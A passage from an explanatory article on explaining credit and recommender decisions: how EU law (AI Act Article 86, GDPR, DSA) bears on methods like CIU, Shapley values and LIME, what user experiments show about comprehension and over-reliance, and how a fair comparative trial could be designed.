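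It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right applies from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept that date but postponed most duties for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, along with the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

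The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that keeps its current credit model might not have to meet the Act's requirements for years, but its duties under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive don't depend on these dates.

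### What recommenders have to reveal

The rules for recommendations are much weaker. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in force for most online platforms since February 2024, requires them to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have for changing them. Small companies are generally exempt.

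This is a global explanation, so every user can get the same text. A video site could comply by stating that it relies mostly on what people have watched and for how long, without explaining why it recommended a particular video to a particular person. The duty applies to platforms that distribute material from their users, such as social networks and marketplaces. It probably doesn't cover Netflix's own catalogue, in which case the "Because you watched" label isn't required by this law or checked under it.

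Methods for explaining single outputs can still help. A platform could calculate the CI of each input for thousands of users and average the results to find which inputs matter most. The platform would have to explain why those inputs matter itself, because the reasons depend on what its designers were trying to achieve.

### Which methods could meet which duties

None of these laws mentions LIME, Shapley values or CIU, so the following assessment is an interpretation, and courts may disagree with parts of it.

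| | US notice of principal reasons | GDPR explanation | Recommender's main parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIU | Suitable if the lender also tests groups of features, but its ranking may differ from the official methods | Suitable if it includes ranges and the threshold | Suitable when averaged over many users |
| Shapley values | Closest to the official methods, but can name a factor that played no part | Show what counted, but not what a change would do | Suitable when averaged over many users |
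| LIME | Risky, because it can get the direction of an influence wrong | Risky, because it describes a surrogate | Possible, with the same risk |
| Counterfactuals | Can leave out a principal reason | Close to the CJEU's suggestion, but need a list of the data used | Unsuitable, because they concern one case |
| A language model's own reasons | Unsuitable without testing | Unsuitable without testing | Unsuitable without testing |

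The Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86 require much the same from a method as the GDPR does, but Article 86 also covers the system's role in the decision, such as whether an employee could overrule it and how often that happens. Changing the system's inputs and observing its outputs cannot reveal this.

A lender that operates in both the US and the EU could select the principal reasons by comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed, then rerun the model to find out what change in each would have led to approval. The comparison would supply the reasons for the US notice, and the reruns would supply most of what the CJEU asks for.

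### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold further information from CK. Austrian law supported this, as a rule denying access whenever an answer would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't permit such a general exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information contains other people's data, as the expert's list of scores would.

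How much an explanation reveals depends on the method. A US notice that only names factors reveals almost nothing about how the lender weighs them. The scorecard's CIs (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) reveal each factor's maximum points as a share of the total. Adding the CUs reveals the applicant's own points, so a competitor who collected letters from people with many different incomes could work out how the lender scores income. Shapley values would reveal nearly as much, because for a scorecard each one is the applicant's points for a factor minus an average that is the same for every applicant.

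A lender could reduce this risk by rounding the numbers or giving only the two or three changes most relevant to the applicant. It has less reason to hide the names of the features it uses, since they reveal little to competitors. Without those names, CK could not have known whether the company had counted her age, sex or address against her.

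## What experiments with users have found

EU law requires explanations that people can understand, and experiments are needed to test whether people understand them. The results so far are mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things.

### Five things to measure

Suppose a lender wants to test a new kind of explanation on volunteers. It could measure at least five things:

| Measure | What the lender would ask or record | How a good result can mislead |
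|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "How clear was this explanation?" | People may like an explanation they have misread |
| Comprehension | Questions about the explanation, such as what a bar's length means | People may understand the chart but not the model |
| Prediction | "Would the model approve this other applicant?" | Common sense about money may be enough |
| Decision quality | How often a loan officer who sees the explanation decides correctly | The officer may be copying a good model |
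| Reliance | How often the officer follows the model when it is right and when it is wrong | The overall rate can hide a failure to catch errors |

Decision quality and reliance on the model matter most for loan officers, doctors and fraud analysts, who decide with a model's help. An applicant refused a loan has other decisions to make, such as whether to correct her data, complain, or save more before applying again. In most of the experiments below, participants act as buyers, doctors or analysts, so the results apply to her only indirectly.

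### Testing CIU on pictures of the gut

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (2021), Knapič, Malhi and colleagues compared CIU with LIME and SHAP. They trained a neural network to recognise bleeding in images from a camera that patients swallow, and it classified 98.6% of the test images correctly. They then gave the same task to 60 people without a medical background. Most had at least a master's degree and a background in science or technology.

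Each participant judged 16 images without help, then judged the same 16 with explanations from one of the three methods. The explanations marked the areas that had influenced the network, but participants didn't see the network's verdict. Finally, they looked at 12 other images with explanations, 5 of which were incorrect, and tried to tell the correct explanations from the incorrect ones. The averages for the three groups of 20 were:

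| | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses without explanations (of 16) | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct diagnoses with explanations (of 16) | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
| Explanations judged correctly (of 12) | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Satisfaction (0 to 5) | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| People who said they understood the explanations (of 20) | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| Minutes taken | 15.6 | 23.2 | 16.3 |

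CIU has the best figure in every row except the last. Knapič and colleagues conclude that it supported people's decisions better than the other methods, but the statistical tests support this less clearly. None of the three groups did significantly better or worse with explanations than without them (p = 0.74 for LIME, 0.46 for SHAP and 0.16 for CIU, where a result counts as significant below 0.05). With explanations, the CIU group made more correct diagnoses than the others, but these differences weren't significant either (p = 0.12 against LIME and 0.07 against SHAP). Almost half of its lead over the LIME group existed before anyone had seen an explanation.

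The best evidence for CIU comes from the 12 images with correct and incorrect explanations. The CIU group scored over 10, while the LIME and SHAP groups scored only a little above 7, the score someone would get by calling every explanation correct. CIU's lead is significant over LIME (p = 0.018) but not over SHAP (p = 0.07). Knapič and colleagues also report one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction, and in these CIU does significantly better than SHAP on both tasks. But they tested seven hypotheses, which makes it more likely that a result is significant by chance. The usual correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.007, and none of the seven results would meet it.

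The study has other weaknesses. Everyone judged the images without help first, so any improvement could come from taking a second look. The analysis treats the two rounds as if different people had taken part, which makes real improvements harder to detect. Participants got about 14 of 16 images right on their own, so the explanations could raise their scores only slightly. With only 20 people per group, the study could reliably detect only large differences between methods.

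The study's main weakness as a test of CIU is that participants never saw a utility value. The CIU explanations outlined important areas in yellow, much like LIME's, while SHAP's marked areas that supported a class in green and areas that counted against it in red. The study therefore compared visual styles as well as explanation methods. A CIU explanation for a loan applicant would look quite different, such as a bar showing that her income is important and that its level is unfavourable.

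Främling co-wrote the paper, so a test by researchers with no stake in CIU would be stronger evidence. The paper recommends larger samples and tests with physicians. It also reports that participants wanted written explanations alongside the pictures and a way to ask for more detail, both of which CIU could provide.

### Reading a chart without knowing what it means

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared Shapley values with a simpler method, occlusion, for explaining QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Occlusion changes one of the patient's features to that of a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex, keeps the others fixed, and reports how much the estimated risk changes. It resembles CIU, but tries only one alternative value, while CIU searches for the best and worst.

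One of their fictitious patients was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. According to the occlusion explanation, difficulty swallowing had increased this risk by 30.8%, her age by 28.7% and indigestion by 22.1%. The six listed effects add up to 108 percentage points, over three times the risk. They can correctly add up to more than the risk because removing any one of the main factors removes most of it. But a patient could easily mistake the numbers for shares of her risk, and CI is easy to misread in the same way.

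The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw Shapley values as a chart. Half of them also saw occlusion as a chart, and the other half saw it as text. They rated their own understanding from 0 to 10:

| | Shapley chart | Occlusion chart | Occlusion text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Rago and colleagues then tested this understanding by asking participants to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The public was right about 32% of the time for Shapley values and 24% for occlusion. The students were right about 24% of the time for Shapley values and 39% for occlusion, and only this last result was reliably better than guessing. These success rates are converted from the odds in the paper.

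This is a poor result, because the page with the explanation had also described what the percentages meant, in words close to the correct answer. Rago and colleagues suggest that the question may have been too hard, and the description of Shapley values was difficult to follow. But 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature in at least three of four cases, which they could do by finding the longest bar, without knowing what its length measured.

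The text made the public feel that they understood more, but no test showed that they did. The effect of the text is also hard to separate from that of the method, because there was no written version of the Shapley values. Rago and colleagues left it out because they couldn't find wording that was both accurate and easy to understand, which is itself a disadvantage of Shapley values for lay readers.

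The type of chart seems to matter less than one might expect. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, showed 546 people Shapley values for predicted house prices. They compared three charts:

- a plain bar chart
- a waterfall plot, in which the bars form a staircase from the average price to the predicted one
- a force plot, in which positive and negative influences push against each other along a single line

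Each participant saw two of the charts and answered nine questions about each. The waterfall plot shows that the influences add up, but people did about equally well with plain bars. They did worse with the force plot in the first of two experiments, where a typical participant answered about 77% of the basic questions correctly with the force plot and 87% with bars. Redesigning the waterfall and force plots made no notable difference, so Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bars.

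The most worrying result from Collaris and colleagues is that, across all three charts, 91% of participants said the predicted price would either rise or fall if a certain feature increased. Shapley values can't show this. A feature can have a positive influence at its present value even if increasing it would lower the output, as with the person whose score was already the highest possible. The researchers suspect that participants relied on common sense, for example that more crime lowers house prices, but the model may not work that way.

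CIU might not prevent this mistake. The empty part of its bar shows that some other value would raise the price, but not whether that value is higher or lower. Stating the range in words would be safer if the explanation also included whether the price rises or falls as the value increases within that range.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) reports that people over-interpret explanations that are easy to understand, such as lists of important features, and are overconfident about the conclusions they draw. Simplifying an explanation can therefore lead more people to misuse it, unless the explanation also states what it leaves out.

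### Predicting what the model will do

People who understand a model should be able to predict its output for a new case. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested this with 46 people who had experience in data science, 24 of whom saw LIME explanations and 22 of whom saw SHAP. The model classified houses in Boston as low, medium or high priced.

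In a trial run, participants paid more attention to feature names such as "crime rate" than to the explanations, so Jalali and colleagues renamed the features F1 to F5. This made the test stricter, because participants could no longer rely on what they knew about houses.

Participants studied one explained house from each price class and then predicted the model's output for two new houses, both of which it misclassified. They then studied further explanations, including some for houses that the model had misclassified, and tried again. The table gives the share of correct predictions:

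| | First attempt | After the further explanations |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 42% | 65% |
| SHAP | 34% | 52% |

Guessing among three classes would be right a third of the time, so the first set of explanations helped little, if at all. The improvement afterwards was large, but participants were making predictions about the same two houses again, and no group saw the examples without explanations. One participant reported always comparing the new house's features with those of the earlier ones, so the examples may have been more useful than the explanations.

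People also misjudged their own understanding. In an earlier task, Jalali and colleagues asked 20 participants which of two houses had been harder to answer questions about. Fifteen chose the first house, and one of them said that by the second it was clear how to use the charts. None of the 15 had answered the questions about the second house correctly.

Some of the confusion came from the SHAP charts, which changed their scale from house to house. A feature with hardly any influence could get a long bar if the other features had even less. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales. This supports Främling's argument that CIU is easier to read because its scale always runs from 0 to 1.

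Rules and counterfactuals don't clearly solve the problem of helping users understand a model. In another experiment, people saw predictions about obesity or about whether a defendant would reoffend. Each person got a LIME explanation, rules (anchors), counterfactuals or, in the control group, no explanation, and had to pick out the features that had mattered to the model. Rules conveyed these features best, while people given counterfactuals understood the model about as well as the control group. But the researchers scored the answers against the features that each explanation named, so the scores show whether people absorbed the explanation, which is easier than understanding the model. The same experiment found that people trusted charts more than text, whereas Rago and colleagues' lay participants trusted text more.

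Users may also lose the understanding an explanation gives them once they no longer see it. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of a model. One group got no explanations. The others got feature importance scores, counterfactuals with a single target, or counterfactuals with a range of values. After a round of practice, all four groups estimated the model's predictions for new houses without any explanations. None of the three groups that had practised with explanations did significantly better than the group that hadn't.

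VanNostrand and colleagues found that ranges had a large advantage over single targets, but their participants could look at the explanation while they answered. This is a reasonable way to test explanations for a refused applicant, who can keep her letter, but it is less suitable for a loan officer who is supposed to learn when a model goes wrong.

### Better estimates and more trust

Röber and colleagues found a benefit during the practice round, when participants could see both the model's prediction and the explanation. Participants shown ranges estimated the true price significantly more accurately than those shown no explanation. Importance scores and single targets also seemed to help a little, but their effects could be due to chance (p = 0.16 and 0.08).

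Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the kinds of explanation, so their results don't support their description of ranges as clearly superior. Ranges beat having no explanation and the other kinds narrowly failed to, but that is weak evidence that ranges are better than the others.

The experiment also used accurate price estimates as a sign that participants understood the model, but a participant could do well by copying the model's prediction without understanding it. In the last part, people chose between letting the model estimate the price and doing it themselves, and those who had seen ranges chose the model more often. This was a good choice on average, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. The ranges may therefore have helped mainly by persuading people to trust a model that was more accurate than they were.

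When the researchers hid three of the ten features from participants, every group relied on the model most of the time and the effect of ranges disappeared. Participants presumably saw that they were missing information and didn't need an explanation to persuade them to rely on the model.

The fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, mentioned earlier, found that explanations made participants more confident but did not improve their decisions. Participants reviewed 3,735 cases in all, covering loans, incomes and maternal health as well as fraud. For each case they saw the model's risk score and, except in the control condition, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values. The researchers varied which version of Shapley values the chart showed but kept its layout the same.

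The table shows four of the eight versions. Accuracy and confidence are given as odds ratios relative to no explanation, so 1 means no effect and 1.5 means 50% higher odds. Clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from people who share the known features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
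| A value for each feature, drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from people with a chosen output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the effects on accuracy is statistically significant, though the explanations may still have helped. For the third version, the margin of error extends to an odds ratio of about 1.7, which would raise accuracy from 70% to 80%. But the study found no sign that the versions that increased confidence most also improved decisions.

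The usual computed scores for explanations didn't predict people's reactions either. Participants rated the version in the last row as confusing, although it named the fewest influential features, which researchers often assume makes an explanation easier to understand. Across all cases, participants tended to be less confident when explanations were more concentrated.

### Relying on the model when it is wrong

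Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide it. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications, and an officer can follow or overrule it:

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows the model when it is wrong | 70% | 90% | 50% |
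| Correct decisions (of 100) | 62 | 74 | 82 |
| Model's errors caught (of 20) | 6 | 2 | 10 |

The persuasive explanation adds 12 correct decisions but reduces the number of model errors the officer catches from 6 to 2. In an experiment that measured only accuracy, it would look like a success. If the economy changed and the model were right about only 40 applications in 100, the same explanation would reduce correct decisions from 46 to 42, while the informative explanation would raise them to 66.

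Röber and colleagues' results could come from either kind of explanation, because the study reports how often people chose the model but not whether they avoided it when it was wrong. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Rising confidence with unchanged accuracy is a good reason for this warning, but it doesn't directly measure over-reliance. Their participants made many more mistakes when the model's score was far from the truth. They may have followed the model, or those cases may have been hard for both people and the model.

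Other experiments have had mixed results on how explanations affect reliance. In some, explanations improved decisions when the model was right, and in others they made people follow the model more when it was wrong. Both effects can occur in the same experiment, as with the persuasive explanation in the table.

### Explanations with nothing in them

An empty explanation is worded like a reason but contains no useful information. A lender might write, "We refused your application because our assessment of your circumstances was unfavourable." If this satisfied applicants as much as a real explanation, researchers could not use applicants' satisfaction to judge the real one.

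Film recommenders offer some evidence that weak reasons can persuade people. In Herlocker and colleagues' experiment, mentioning the system's past success rate persuaded people almost as well as showing the ratings of similar viewers. But weak reasons don't always work. Feng and colleagues found that generic film descriptions did no better than no explanation.

None of the experiments on LIME, SHAP and CIU described here gave a group empty explanations. Where one group got no explanation, people in the other groups may therefore have responded to the content of their explanations or merely to being given a reason. The fraud study partly separates these possibilities, because all eight versions looked the same on the screen. One version had almost no effect on confidence (an odds ratio of 1.02), while another raised it by more than half. The content therefore seems to have affected people's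 confidence but not their accuracy.

### Why people like explanations that don't help them

A good explanation of a wrong prediction looks just like a good explanation of a right one. If a fraud model wrongly flags a payment because of its size and the time of day, the explanation will be a tidy chart with long bars for those two features. The chart accurately reflects the model's reasoning, and the analyst may find it clear and convincing. To catch the error, she needs information the model lacks, such as that this customer always pays her suppliers at night.

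People also judge an explanation partly by how easy it is to read. In a study by Rago and colleagues, replacing a chart with text raised lay participants' feeling of understanding by about a point. A well-designed page can raise that feeling even if it leaves out the facts someone needs for the decision.

Expertise doesn't necessarily protect people. In the study by Collaris and colleagues, participants who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower on the questions. Rago and colleagues cite research in which intensive care doctors' reported understanding of explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations affected their behaviour.

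Users who are more satisfied with an explanation sometimes also perform better. Collaris and colleagues found that people who considered a chart informative also tended to answer more questions correctly. In the endoscopy study, the more satisfied members of the SHAP group made more correct diagnoses, but in the LIME group the less satisfied members did. Knapič and colleagues suggest that the better participants noticed LIME's faults. A lender can't know in advance which of these patterns its explanations will produce, so it has to test understanding separately.

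### A fair trial of CIU against influence charts

A trial could easily favour one method through the choice of question. For the applicant with a 45% chance of approval, an influence chart would show that her income lowered her chance by 20 points compared with the average. A CIU chart would show that changing only her income could move her chance to anywhere from 30% to 80%. If the lender requires 50%, people with the CIU chart can work out whether a different income could get her the loan, but people with the influence chart can't. Only people with the influence chart can tell whether her income counted against her compared with the average applicant. A fair trial should ask both questions and report the answers separately.

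An experiment comparing influence charts with Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU) charts should have at least four groups, given no explanation, an empty explanation, an influence chart or a CIU chart. All groups should see the same cases and predictions. They should also see the same information about the model's confidence and accuracy, since Cau and Spano (2025) studied the effect of showing these along with explanations in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*. Both charts should use plain bars, similar colours and equally careful instructions. Two more groups could each get one of the methods in words, since text and charts can have different effects.

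The cases should include some that are difficult for each method:

- an applicant who is average in every respect, whose influences are all zero
- the applicant with both a recent default and very high debts, for whom CIU has to test the two together
- an applicant for whom a higher value of some feature would make things worse
- a man who would have got the loan if he had been a woman

Participants should act as the applicant and choose what to do next, such as saving more, correcting a record or complaining. The researchers can check any proposed change by rerunning the model. They should also ask how sure participants are of each answer, because a real applicant who is confident in a wrong answer could waste years of effort. A separate group of loan officers could decide cases with the model's help, including enough cases the model gets wrong for the researchers to measure over-reliance.

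Some questions should check for likely misreadings of each chart, such as thinking that a CI of 0.64 means age accounts for 64% of the result, or that a positive influence means more of the feature would be better. If many people make these mistakes, a clearer label may fix the problem, and the researchers should try one before rejecting the method.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the endoscopy study. Collaris and colleagues calculated that they needed about 288 people to detect medium-sized differences between three charts, and about 100 more for each additional chart. Four groups would need roughly 400 people, and six about 600. Online recruitment makes this affordable, as Collaris and colleagues paid their participants £3 each. Researchers who developed neither method should run the trial and publish their questions and planned analysis before they collect data.
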